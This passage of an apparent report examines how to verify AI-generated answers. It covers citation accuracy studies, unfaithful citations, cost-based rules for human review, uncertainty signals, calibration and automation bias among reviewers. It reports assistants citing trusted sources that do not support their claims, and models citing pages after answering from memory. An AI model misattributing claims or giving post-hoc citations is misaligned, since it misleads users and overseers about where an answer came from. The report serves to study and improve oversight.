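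Of 1,053 answers that contained direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with them. The rate ranged from 4% for Copilot to 20% for Gemini. Checking that each quotation appeared word for word in its source could have caught many of these errors.

Long lists of sources did not necessarily make answers easier to check. Under an answer about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, Perplexity listed nine articles by the Belgian broadcaster VRT but used only three. The others included a report on a mumps outbreak in 2012. Journalists at the Finnish broadcaster Yle used the term "ceremonial citations" for references that look thorough but don't support the text. According to the EBU, checking a single answer could take several hours, far longer than most users would spend.

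The graders' employers had a stake in the outcome because they want AI companies to give them more control over their content and more prominent links, and one of them, CBC/Radio-Canada, was suing OpenAI. But many of the problems were obvious, such as broken links and quotations missing from the cited page. The assistants were also improving. In the BBC's evaluations, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% about six months later, although Gemini's rate of sourcing problems hardly changed. According to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), the EBU was still quoting the 2025 figures in July 2026, but those figures come from tests of models that are now well over a year old.

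### More accurate answers with weaker sources

A 2026 analysis of Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results, suggests that accuracy and source support can move in opposite directions. *Google AI Overviews* (Chandler, 2026) reports that Oumi, an AI startup, did the analysis for *The New York Times*, running 4,326 searches with the short factual questions in SimpleQA. The summaries were accurate 85% of the time with Gemini 2 and 91% with Gemini 3.

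The sources got worse over the same period. With Gemini 2, the linked pages did not fully support 37% of the accurate answers, according to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*. With Gemini 3, that share rose to 56%. Multiplying the figures gives the share of all answers that were both accurate and fully supported:

$$0.85\times(1-0.37)\approx 54\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.91\times(1-0.56)\approx 40\%$$

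A user of the newer version was therefore more likely to get a correct answer but less likely to be able to confirm it from the links. This may be because Gemini 3 had learned more of the answers in training and depended less on the pages.

Oumi says its software took a screenshot of each summary, converted it to text and downloaded the linked pages. GPT-5 then judged whether the answer was correct, and Oumi's own model, HallOumi++, judged whether the pages supported each sentence. Oumi adjusted the results for the judges' error rates, which it had measured by hand. A Google spokesperson said the study had "serious holes", according to Search Engine Roundtable's *New Study Points to Holes In AI Overviews*. Some caution is warranted because short trivia questions aren't typical searches, and any page that the software failed to download properly could look like missing support. But both rounds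 used the same general method, so these faults are less likely to explain the whole rise from 37% to 56%.

### Supported claims that are still wrong

Even a citation that supports its claim can mislead, because the source may be wrong, outdated or biased. In the EBU study, Copilot answered a question about bird flu by stating that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford, citing a BBC article from 2006. Other assistants took claims from satirical columns without mentioning that the columns were satire. Such claims would pass an entailment test if they matched the source text.

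Partisan sources are harder to recognise. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that NewsGuard, which sells reliability ratings for news websites, tested seven chatbots on election questions in 2026. Of 168 answers, 48.2% cited at least one partisan site designed to look like a local newspaper, and only one answer identified such a site as partisan. NewsGuard benefits commercially from publicising the problem, and its audit doesn't establish that the answers were false.

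The remedy is to judge sources separately from claims. A benefits service can do this when it labels the documents in its index, and can display each document's date next to the citation. A general chatbot that searches the open web has to judge unfamiliar sites while the user waits, which is much harder.

Omissions also need a separate check. A service can list the conditions that an answer to each type of question must mention, and software can check that each one is there. For Carer's Allowance, the list would include the mother's qualifying benefit. This works only for questions someone has anticipated, but those probably include most of the common ones.

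### When the model did not use the source it cites

Even a correct citation can misrepresent where an answer came from. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the document was among those retrieved, supports the statement, and helped cause the model to write it. A model that learned in training that Berlin is Germany's capital may answer from memory and then cite a retrieved page that agrees. Wallat and colleagues call this correct but unfaithful citation post-rationalisation, and consider citations found after the answer is written unfaithful by design. Citations made during writing may be faithful, but are not guaranteed to be.

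The researchers tested this with Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that its developer, Cohere, had trained to give sourced answers. For each question from a large set of real user queries, the model received five Wikipedia passages and wrote an answer with citations. The researchers then took a short cited phrase from the answer, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a document that had not been its source. They ran the question again to see whether the model would now cite the altered document for that phrase.

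When the phrase reappeared in the new answer, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time if the document was a random one, 57% if the model had classified it as relevant but not cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else. The added phrases contained no facts, so the model seems to have often picked citations by matching words.

The 57% measures how often the model cited an altered document under the most effective of three conditions, not the share of ordinary citations that are unfaithful. The result could also have other explanations, because a relevant document with a matching phrase is a more plausible source than a random one. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that they tested one model on one dataset, and that inserting text may have changed how the model produced its answer.

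An unfaithful citation may not harm the reader. If the guidance does give the limit as £204, the carer can rely on that figure however the model arrived at it. Wallat and colleagues are more concerned about law and medicine, where documents are complex and a reader may not be able to tell whether a passage supports a conclusion.

A model that answers from memory and cites a matching page will look reliable until the page changes. When a new earnings limit takes effect in April 2027, the model might keep giving the old figure of £204 even though the index holds the new one. An operator can test for this in advance by replacing £204 with an invented figure in a private copy of the guidance and asking the question again. If the answer is still £204, it probably came from the model's weights.

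### Whether citations make people trust wrong answers

Few users seem to open the sources. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links, and people may well overstate how often they check. Those who don't click can treat a citation only as a sign of quality. The names of the sources seem to matter. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026) reports that another survey linked trust in AI answers to the news brands they cite. Both articles appeared in *Press Gazette*, a trade publication for journalists, whose readers have an interest in the second result.

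An assistant can do harm by attributing a claim to a trusted source that does not support it. Perplexity told a user that the German news programme *Tagesschau* describes Viktor Orbán's rule as authoritarian, but the page it cited contained no such description. In separate BBC research that the EBU cites, just over a third of British adults said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately, and 42% said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary of it contained errors.

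These surveys measure self-reported trust. They can't establish how much a citation increases belief in a false answer, because people who trust AI more may also use different tools or ask different questions. Wallat and colleagues called for more research on how citations affect trust. In the research mentioned earlier, a language model's convincing errors made people worse at checking claims. That result points to a real danger, but it doesn't separate the effect of citations from that of fluent writing.

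An operator can measure the effect of citations by showing the same wrong answers to two randomly chosen groups, one with citations and one without, and comparing how many people in each group accept the answers. A third group could see citations with the supporting sentence printed next to each claim. If that group rejects more of the wrong answers without rejecting more of the right ones, the extra text is worth the space.

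## Choosing which answers a person must check

A failed source check prevents harm only if the service acts on it, often by having a person read the answer. People can't read every answer, so the service needs a rule that weighs the cost of each review against the loss it is likely to prevent.

### When a review is worth its cost

Let $p$ be the probability that an answer is wrong and $L$ the loss if it goes out wrong. A reviewer catches and corrects a share $k$ of the wrong answers they see, and each review costs $c$. Reviewing the answer prevents an expected loss of $pkL$, so, by the same test as for any other check, it is worthwhile when

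$$p\,k\,L > c, \quad\text{that is, when } p > \frac{c}{kL}$$

If a wrong answer loses £500, reviewers catch 65% of wrong answers and each review costs £5, the threshold for review is a 5/325, or about 1.5%, chance of error. An answer with a 3% chance of being wrong is worth reviewing, because the review costs £5 and saves £9.75 on average.

*Act or Escalate?* (DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives a simpler version in which the person is always right, which would lower the threshold here to 1%. Less reliable reviewers raise the threshold, so fewer answers are worth sending to them. It also rises if reviewers sometimes spoil correct answers. If they spoil one in a hundred, at the same £500 loss, the threshold doubles from 1.5% to 3%.

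The size of the loss usually matters more than either of these. Wrongly telling the carer that they don't qualify costs them about £4,500, which puts the threshold at 0.17%. A weekly rate that is 10p out costs about £5 over a year, and a £5 review isn't worth it even if the answer is certainly wrong.

When there are too few reviewers to check every answer above the threshold, the service should start with the answers where review saves the most per pound spent. These aren't always the answers most likely to be wrong. If a reviewer catches 65% of errors, checking an answer with a 20% chance of a £20 error saves £2.60 on average, while checking one with a 1% chance of a £4,500 error saves about £29. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) makes this argument and adds that reviewers can't fix some errors. An adviser can correct a misquoted limit in a minute, but only the carer knows whether the mother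 gets Attendance Allowance. On the paper's benchmark, ranking answers by review value barely differed from ranking them by risk on one measure and did better on another, given the paper's assumptions about which errors people can fix.

For some subjects nobody has a usable estimate of $p$. To be 95% confident that an error rate is below 0.17%, a service would need about 1,750 reviewed answers with no mistakes, and a rare type of question may never produce that many. The practical solution is to require review of every answer on those subjects. A benefits service might send an adviser every answer that refuses someone money and every answer about a rule that changed in the past month. It can drop a subject from the list once the review records justify it.

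### Signals that an answer may be wrong

The easiest signal to obtain is the model's own stated confidence, but models estimate their own accuracy poorly. DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models decisions such as whether a lender would approve a loan, and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it passed a case to a person. The models were overconfident in 66% of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini underestimated its accuracy by up to 38 percentage points on some conditions and overestimated it by up to 27 on others, even though its average implied accuracy of 80% was close to its actual 78%.

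Letting the model decide when to ask for help adds another source of error. In the same study, some models kept most cases even when they were only slightly more likely to be right than wrong, while others escalated most cases at 90% accuracy. Telling GPT-5-mini how serious errors were and giving it more time to reason raised its share of correct decisions from 64.7% to 87.1%. But the prompt already stated the expected accuracy, so one line of code could have made all the decisions correctly. It is safer to use the model's confidence as one input and apply the threshold in code.

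Another signal is whether the model gives the same answer when asked again. Different wording doesn't matter, so software groups the repeated answers by meaning and measures how widely they spread over the groups. This measure is called semantic entropy. If a share $q_m$ of $K$ answers has meaning $m$, the entropy, scaled to run from 0 to 1, is

$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln K}\sum_m q_m \ln q_m$$

| How five answers divide by meaning | Semantic entropy |
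|---|---|
| All agree | 0 |
| Four against one | 0.31 |
| Three against two | 0.42 |
| Two, two and one | 0.66 |
| All differ | 1 |

Sarkar's *Precision Auditing* uses this scale with five answers and a threshold of 0.6. These settings may suit questions about figures, where answers can differ in many ways. On a yes-or-no question the score can't exceed 0.42, so a model that said yes to the carer three times and no twice would not trigger a review.

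Repeated answers can also agree and still be wrong. A model that learned the £151 limit may give it every time. In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) asked three small open models questions about company filings and compared each answer with eight repeats. On the harder of two question sets, 15% to 23% of the answers that all eight repeats agreed with were wrong.

Wang also trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict errors from the model's internal activity. Reviewing the 20% of one model's answers that the probe rated most likely to be wrong caught 45% of the errors. Selecting the same number by the model's own true-or-false judgement of its answers caught 37%, and selecting them at random caught 20%. Because 30% of the answers were wrong, reviewing 20% of them could have caught at most about 66% of the errors. The probe works only on models that the operator runs itself, and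 it lost accuracy when Wang moved it from one set of financial questions to another.

Retrieval scores are useful mainly when they are low. If even the best passage matches the question poorly, the collection probably lacks the answer. A high score is weaker evidence, since the old leaflet in the earlier example scored 0.99. Two retrieved passages that give different limits would be a better reason to call an adviser.

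A failed source check gives the reviewer somewhere to start. In *Show Your Work*, which concerns eligibility rules for clinical trials, a model must quote source text as evidence for each label it assigns, and a second model judges whether the quotation supports the label. A person can then review the labels that fail.

The choice of checker affects which answers are sent for human review. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran five checkers on the same AI-written answers about scientific papers. The checkers rejected from about 3% to about 18% of the citations. When three of them were compared in pairs, one accepted 60% to 80% of the citations that the other had flagged. Much of the difference came from false alarms by the strict checkers, so replacing a lenient checker with a strict one could send many correct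 answers to reviewers.

All of these signals can miss an omission, such as the one in the "yes" given to the carer. Unless some of the repeated answers mention the mother's benefit, only mandatory review of the subject will send the carer's answer to an adviser.

### From scores to probabilities

An entropy of 0.31 can't be used in the review rule until someone has counted how often answers with that score are wrong. Matching scores to observed error rates is called calibration. Error estimates are well calibrated if they match those rates, so that 2% of the answers given a 2% chance of error are wrong.

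The simplest method is to group similar past answers and look up how often reviewers overturned them. Small groups give erratic rates, so Oni, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication*, blend each group's record with a starting estimate $\pi$:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{e + \kappa\pi}{n + \kappa}$$

Reviewers have overturned $e$ of the $n$ answers in the group, and the starting estimate counts for as much as $\kappa$ reviews. Oni and colleagues set $\kappa$ to 4. With a starting estimate of 10%, one overturned answer in 16 gives an estimate of 7%, and four in 200 give 2.2%. The starting estimate matters less as reviews accumulate.

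Poor calibration costs money whether the system estimates the risk of error too low or too high. If an answer has a 3% chance of being wrong but the system estimates 1%, the answer goes unreviewed, although a review would have saved £4.75 after costs. If the true chance is 1% and the estimate is 3%, the review costs £5 but is worth only £3.25. Calibration is especially hard to check at low thresholds, because 100 past answers will contain about one error at a rate of 1% and about three at a rate of 3%, which is too small a difference to distinguish the two rates reliably.

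Calibration alone doesn't make a signal useful. If 8% of answers are wrong, a system that assigns every answer an 8% chance of error is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help a person choose which ones to check.

### Thresholds with a guarantee

Conformal methods avoid estimating $p$. The operator chooses what share of errors the system should flag, and the method finds a threshold that achieves it under one assumption. Goo and colleagues apply this to citations. They take $n$ citations that people have labelled unsupported, have a checker score each for support, and sort the scores from lowest to highest. To catch a share $1-\alpha$ of unsupported citations, the system flags every new citation that scores no higher than

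$$\tau = s_{(j)}, \qquad j = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where $s_{(j)}$ is the $j$-th lowest score. With 99 labelled citations and a target of 90%, the threshold is the 90th lowest. A new unsupported citation is equally likely to fall into any of the 100 positions among and around those 99 scores, so it has a 90% chance of falling at or below the 90th.

The argument works for any checker, although a poor checker will flag more sound citations to reach the same target. The "+1" matters when labels are scarce. In tests with 25 labelled citations, a threshold without this correction caught 85% of unsupported citations, and the conformal threshold caught 92%. A 99% target needs at least 99 labelled errors.

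The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the new errors and the labelled ones behave like random draws from the same pool. This assumption fails easily. Goo and colleagues first set their threshold on easy cases, made by pairing claims with the wrong passage from the same paper. A threshold that caught 90% of these errors caught only 37% of harder ones, in which people had judged that a passage did not support the claim. A threshold set to catch 98% of the easy errors still caught only 61% of the harder ones. Recalibrating on the harder cases restores the guarantee but sends more citations to reviewers. The low review loads in the paper, about 3% of citations for one research tool and 6% for another, look optimistic because they come from the threshold set on easy cases.

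For a benefits service, the assumption fails every April, when new limits produce new kinds of error. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that such a shift requires recalibration and that failed retrieval undermines the method altogether.

Some systems use a conformal threshold to delete doubtful claims instead of flagging them. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that the factuality guarantee failed when the calibration claims came from a different model, or when they planted plausible falsehoods among the claims. Planting similar falsehoods in the calibration data brought factuality back to the target, but many more answers came out empty. An empty answer counts as factual, so a system can meet a strict target by deleting almost everything. Sending empty answers to a reviewer would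 at least get the user a reply.

The guarantee also covers only how many errors the system flags, not how many reviewers catch. If the system flags 90% of errors and reviewers catch 65% of those, the service corrects about 59% of all errors.

### Learning when to hand over

Software can also learn the review rule from experience, an approach called learning to defer. Early versions, from 2018 and 2020, trained a model together with a rule for handing cases to an expert. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) leave the model unchanged and learn how accurate it is at each confidence level while experts work through a queue.

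A queue changes the rule because each review delays the ones behind it. Saketos and colleagues prove that the best policy adds the cost of this delay to the cost of the review, so the threshold rises with the backlog. In the £500 example, a backlog that adds £5 in delay costs doubles the threshold to 3.1%. An answer that would be reviewed when the queue is short might therefore go unreviewed when it is long. In their tests, tracking the queue was essential when experts were slow and made no difference when experts could finish each case before the next arrived.

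The system also learns only from the answers it sends to experts. If the first few answers in a group are right, it may stop sending that group for review, and it then gets no further data to show whether stopping was a mistake. The algorithm in the paper avoids this by using a deliberately low estimate of accuracy. Over a run of 50,000 questions, five correct answers out of five give an estimate of only 7%, while 500 out of 500 give 97%. A simpler remedy is to keep reviewing a small random sample of the answers that seem safe.

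The paper assumes that experts are always right, and its tests used mathematics and medical exam questions, which have a single correct answer. A benefits service would have to adjust the rule to account for errors that its advisers miss.

### Ten thousand answers

Suppose a service produces 10,000 answers, of which 800 are wrong. An automatic check flags 70% of the wrong answers (560) and 10% of the correct ones (920), so 1,480 answers go to reviewers. The reviewers catch and correct 65% of the wrong answers they receive.

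| Answers reviewed | Number of reviews | Errors corrected | Still wrong | Cost at £5 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 8.0% | £0 |
| Random sample | 1,480 | 77 | 7.2% | £7,400 |
| Flagged answers | 1,480 | 364 | 4.4% | £7,400 |
| All | 10,000 | 520 | 2.8% | £50,000 |

Using the check to choose which answers people review corrects almost five times as many errors as random review for the same money. It still leaves 436 wrong answers. Reviewers never saw 240 of these because the check didn't select them, so even perfect reviewers would bring the error rate down only to 2.4%.

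The error rate among the unreviewed answers determines whether to stop there. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives a formula for it:

$$\text{unreviewed error rate} = \pi_0\,\frac{1-R}{1-b}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the original error rate, $R$ the share of errors that the check flags, and $b$ the share of answers reviewed. In the example this is 0.08 × 0.3 / 0.852, or 2.8%. (It matches the last row of the table by coincidence.)

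That is above the 1.5% threshold for a £500 loss, so under the rule the unflagged answers should be reviewed too. The extra 8,520 reviews would cost £42,600 and prevent 156 errors worth £78,000. Reviewing only the flagged answers is the best policy when an error costs between about £20 and £273. If errors cost less than this, no review is worth its cost, and if they cost more, every answer is worth reviewing. A service with costlier errors may have too few reviewers to check more than the flagged answers, but it should treat this as a staff shortage rather than the best available policy.

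These figures assume that reviewers never make a correct answer wrong and that they catch 65% of errors under every policy. Reviewers who read 10,000 mostly correct answers may well catch a smaller share.

### Selective review of generated text

Sarkar, an architect at the IT company Wipro, reports much better results than those in the example. In a simulated study, GPT-4-Turbo used retrieval to answer 1,000 questions about company earnings reports. An answer went to one of five experts if its semantic entropy was high or it failed a source check.

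| Answers reviewed | Share reviewed | Hallucinations caught | Expert hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 96.4% | 12.5 |
| Uncertain or poorly supported | 16.8% | 91.2% | 2.1 |
| Random sample | 10% | 9.8% | 1.25 |

The random sample was smaller than the targeted one, but a random sample of 16.8% would still have caught only about 16%, so most of the difference came from how the answers were selected rather than from the sample size.

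The selection was surprisingly good. If the experts were equally accurate under both policies, the triggers must have flagged about 95% of the hallucinations. The article's other figures imply that they flagged only about 7% of the correct answers. Wang's signals did far worse on similar material, even allowing for the higher error rate there. Questions whose answer is a number from a report may suit a source check unusually well, because a wrong number often doesn't appear in the passage.

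The study's evidence is also limited. It has one author and uses an old model and a simulated set of questions. The article describes a second set of 1,000 questions about legal contracts but gives no results for them. The 91.2% figure is enough reason for an operator to test the design, but it is a poor basis for deciding how many reviewers to hire.

Oni and colleagues at the drug company Bristol Myers Squibb used GPT-5-mini to identify which changes of treatment began a new "line of therapy" in the histories of 136 people with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. Clinicians had already judged the same changes for an earlier study, so the researchers could simulate different orders of review and count the patients whose records still contained a mistake.

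To bring that share down to 5%, clinicians had to review 81.9% of patients in random order, or 62.2% if they started with the patients the model was least confident about. Using estimates based on the clinicians' earlier corrections reduced this to 44.6%. If they could have reviewed only the patients whose records were actually wrong, they would have needed to review 29.8%.

The corrections were informative because the errors clustered. Switches to a different class of drug made up 62.6% of all treatment changes but only 5.4% of the model's errors, while changes that involved a transplant made up 8.7% of the changes and 34% of the errors. A benefits service could look for similar clusters, such as in questions about pension contributions. However, the simulation counted every clinician decision as correct. A decision about a new line of therapy is also much simpler to score than a paragraph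 of advice.

### Risk scores in breast screening

The best test of using risk scores to direct human attention comes from a breast screening trial in Sweden. The trial used a non-generative AI that scores X-ray images, so its results are evidence about allocating reviewers but not about hallucination.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected* (Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that used AI to decide how many radiologists should read each breast scan. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women either to the usual reading by two radiologists or to a system in which the AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. Scans that scored 10 still went to two radiologists, and the rest went to one. The AI group needed 61,248 readings, 44.2% fewer than the 109,692 in the other group. Radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other,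 with no significant increase in false positives.

The single reader could still have missed cancers despite the higher detection rate. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) therefore counted the cancers that doctors diagnosed between screening rounds or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the group without AI. The difference could be due to chance, but the result ruled out a 20% increase, the limit the researchers had set. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer got a correct all-clear.

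The trial can't separate the effect of the risk scores from that of the AI's other help, because the software also marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk scans. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) points out that the trial also didn't measure deaths from breast cancer or the diagnosis of harmless cancers. The most important difference from chatbot use is that a radiologist read every scan, so the trial provides no evidence for releasing a chatbot's low-risk answers unread.

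*AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026), a Spanish trial, compared two ways of reading scans from the same 31,301 women. In one, two radiologists read every scan without AI. In the other, no radiologist read the scans that the AI rated low-risk, and two radiologists read the rest with its help. The AI procedure cut the radiologists' workload by 63.6% and found 15.2% more cancers, but it also recalled 14.8% more women for further tests, which failed the trial's standard for recalls. However, *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a meta-analysis, found that using AI to sort scans by risk reduced recalls by 11% on average.

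Screening programmes can judge these systems because missed cancers are usually discovered later. A wrong answer about Carer's Allowance may never be discovered, since a carer who believes it has no reason to complain. A benefits service that releases answers without a person reading them therefore has to search for missed errors itself.

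## Getting reviewers to catch the errors they are sent

The 10,000-answer example assumed that reviewers miss 35% of the wrong answers they read. In a 2025 simulation with doctors, the miss rate was nearly twice as high.

### Twenty doctors and eighteen drafts

Biro and colleagues published the simulation in *npj Digital Medicine*. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington took part. Each reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients and could edit them before "sending" them.

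Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists the serious errors in four of the drafts. One misspelled a drug's name, and another gave outdated advice on Covid-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave generic advice about stomach viruses when a child had signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

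Between 13 and 15 of the 20 doctors missed each error, and only one caught all four. On average, the doctors missed the errors in two thirds of the wrong drafts. Between 35% and 45% sent each wrong draft unedited. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth must have edited the draft and left the error in. Counting edits is therefore a poor way to tell whether review is working. The doctors' own opinion is no better a guide, because 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% believed the drafts were safe to use.

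The study was small, and every doctor worked from AI drafts, so it can't show how many doctors would have missed the blood clot when writing their own replies. Still, a catch rate of about a third makes a large difference to the 10,000-answer example.

| Answers reviewed | Reviewers catch | Errors corrected | Still wrong | Cost per corrected error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged (1,480) | 65% | 364 | 4.4% | £20 |
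| Flagged (1,480) | 30% | 168 | 6.3% | £44 |
| All (10,000) | 30% | 240 | 5.6% | £208 |

More wrong answers remain when reviewers read every answer but catch only 30% of the errors they see than when they read only the flagged answers and catch 65%. Reading every answer also costs almost seven times as much. A service with weak reviewers should improve their catch rate before sending them more to read.

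### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is the best-studied reason reviewers miss errors. Psychologists first described it in aviation. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), attributed it to people having limited attention and giving less of it to a machine that is usually right.

Sánchez considers an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest estimate of the effect. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists were less affected, rating 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

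Each of those suggestions was a single category. A language model also writes confident prose around its answer, which might well make the problem worse, but Sánchez found no study that tested this directly.

Reviewers also defer more when an answer is hard to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, and non-specialists and juniors agree with wrong advice more often. The doctors in the simulation were qualified, but they apparently had no source document to compare with the drafts. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that physicians without a source document caught about a quarter to a third of planted omissions, and that its best automatic checkers caught 24.6% to 36.9% of omissions in clinical notes. A reviewer's advantage over software in noticing omissions may therefore depend on what the reviewer already knows about the case.

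Time pressure probably matters too. The researchers who ran the simulation suggest that doctors may be "so overextended that any technology promising a reprieve is eagerly adopted", but they did not vary the workload to test this.

Under better conditions, people can be very good reviewers. *For the record*, a review of software that writes up medical appointments, cites a study in which human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Someone who spoke or heard the words has a good idea of what the note should contain, an advantage that a benefits adviser lacks when reading a chatbot's draft about a stranger.

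### When a person and an AI do worse together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined the results of 106 experiments on people working with AI, published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than whichever of people or AI did better alone.

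The average combines two opposite results. The combination beat both people and the AI by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, but adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 when the AI was better. One set of experiments in the analysis used an AI that was 73% accurate on two different tasks.

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |
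| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the machine. If so, advisers should review the questions they answer better than the model does, such as which facts a user has left out. Asking them to recalculate sums that the software gets right may only add mistakes.

These experiments used models that are now outdated, and about 85% of the results came from choices among fixed options. Tasks that involved creating something, which are closer to editing a draft, showed a small gain that could have been due to chance. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference on average.

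### Giving professionals faulty advice

More recent trials have used language models and inserted errors on purpose. *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, in NEJM Clinician, describes a trial in which 44 doctors worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. Researchers randomly assigned them to receive either sound suggestions or suggestions with serious errors. The doctors who received the faulty advice did significantly worse, even though all of them had completed a 20-hour course on AI.

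A doctor can also agree with a wrong suggestion without being influenced by it, because a case that misleads the model may mislead the doctor too. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, allowed for this by generating suggestions in every consultation and hiding them in some. Thirteen family doctors held 260 consultations with simulated patients. When the AI was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched its suggestion 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% if they couldn't. The study was small, so this 17-point difference might be chance. If it is real, most of the agreement with wrong suggestions would have happened even with the suggestions hidden. Across all consultations, showing the suggestions raised the share in which the doctor listed the correct diagnosis from 62.3%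 to 74.6%. One author works for the company that makes the software.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested the setup most like a chatbot with citations. They had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions, then showed them an AI's answer with its sources. The physicians judged whether the sources supported the AI's answer and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Of 736 decisions, 110 changed from wrong to right and 23 from right to wrong.

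Citations seem to have contributed to both kinds of change. When a physician had been right and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases where no source seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 where one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the support at random, so the questions with apparent support may have been harder. Trusting a supported answer was reasonable on average, since the AI was right on 92.9% of the questions where a majority of physicians saw support, compared with 65.8% of the others.

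The result suggests that automatic source checks and human reviewers may miss many of the same errors. A source check will pass a wrong answer when its source appears to support it, and reviewers may also tend to accept such answers.

### Changing how reviewers work

The easiest improvement is probably to print the supporting passage next to each claim. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI answers with one of three aids: the full document, passages that keyword search had found in it, or a language model's explanation of whether the claim had support. With the passages, they worked faster than with the full document and about as well. The explanations also sped them up, but made them trust the AI too much and lowered their accuracy.

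Reviewers have to read the passages for this to work. In a fact-checking study, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), 64% of participants opened both available passages for every claim. Far fewer ChatGPT users say they follow links, perhaps because checking was the participants' whole task and the passages were one click away. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) cites research in which verifying sources helped people decide when to rely on an answer, though some still relied on wrong answers.

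A warning signal may also help. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two doctors trained in using AI assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a rating and a traffic light that averaged the judgements of three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light. Because language models share mistakes, some wrong answers will get a green light, which could make reviewers check them less carefully.

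Asking reviewers for their own judgement before they see the draft has a more mixed record. This "cognitive forcing" reduces over-reliance but often frustrates people, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). *Who Does What?* (2026) cites work in which it made automation bias worse. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that such measures reduce over-reliance without improving appropriate reliance. A reviewer who only becomes more suspicious will also reject more correct answers.

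*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders directly. Clinicians who saw the AI's diagnosis first scored 85%, those who gave their own first scored 82%, and those without AI scored 75%. The difference between the first two scores could be due to chance, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the AI's diagnosis first scored 8.9 points higher than those who gave their own first. The trial measured average performance with an AI that was usually right, so it provides little evidence about which order helps reviewers catch more wrong drafts.

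It did find a problem with letting the model see the person's view. In a sample of cases, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician had gone first, and 3% of the time when the AI had gone first. An AI that repeats the clinician's diagnoses is a weak check on them. A benefits service could have the adviser read the carer's question and note the conditions that decide the answer before seeing the draft, and keep those notes from the model. Writing the notes takes less time than writing a full answer and is meant to help the adviser spot omissions, though none of these trials tested this approach.

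Planting known errors is the most direct way to measure the catch rate. If reviewers catch a share $k$ of $n$ planted errors, the 95% margin of error is roughly

$$\pm\,1.96\sqrt{\frac{k(1-k)}{n}}$$

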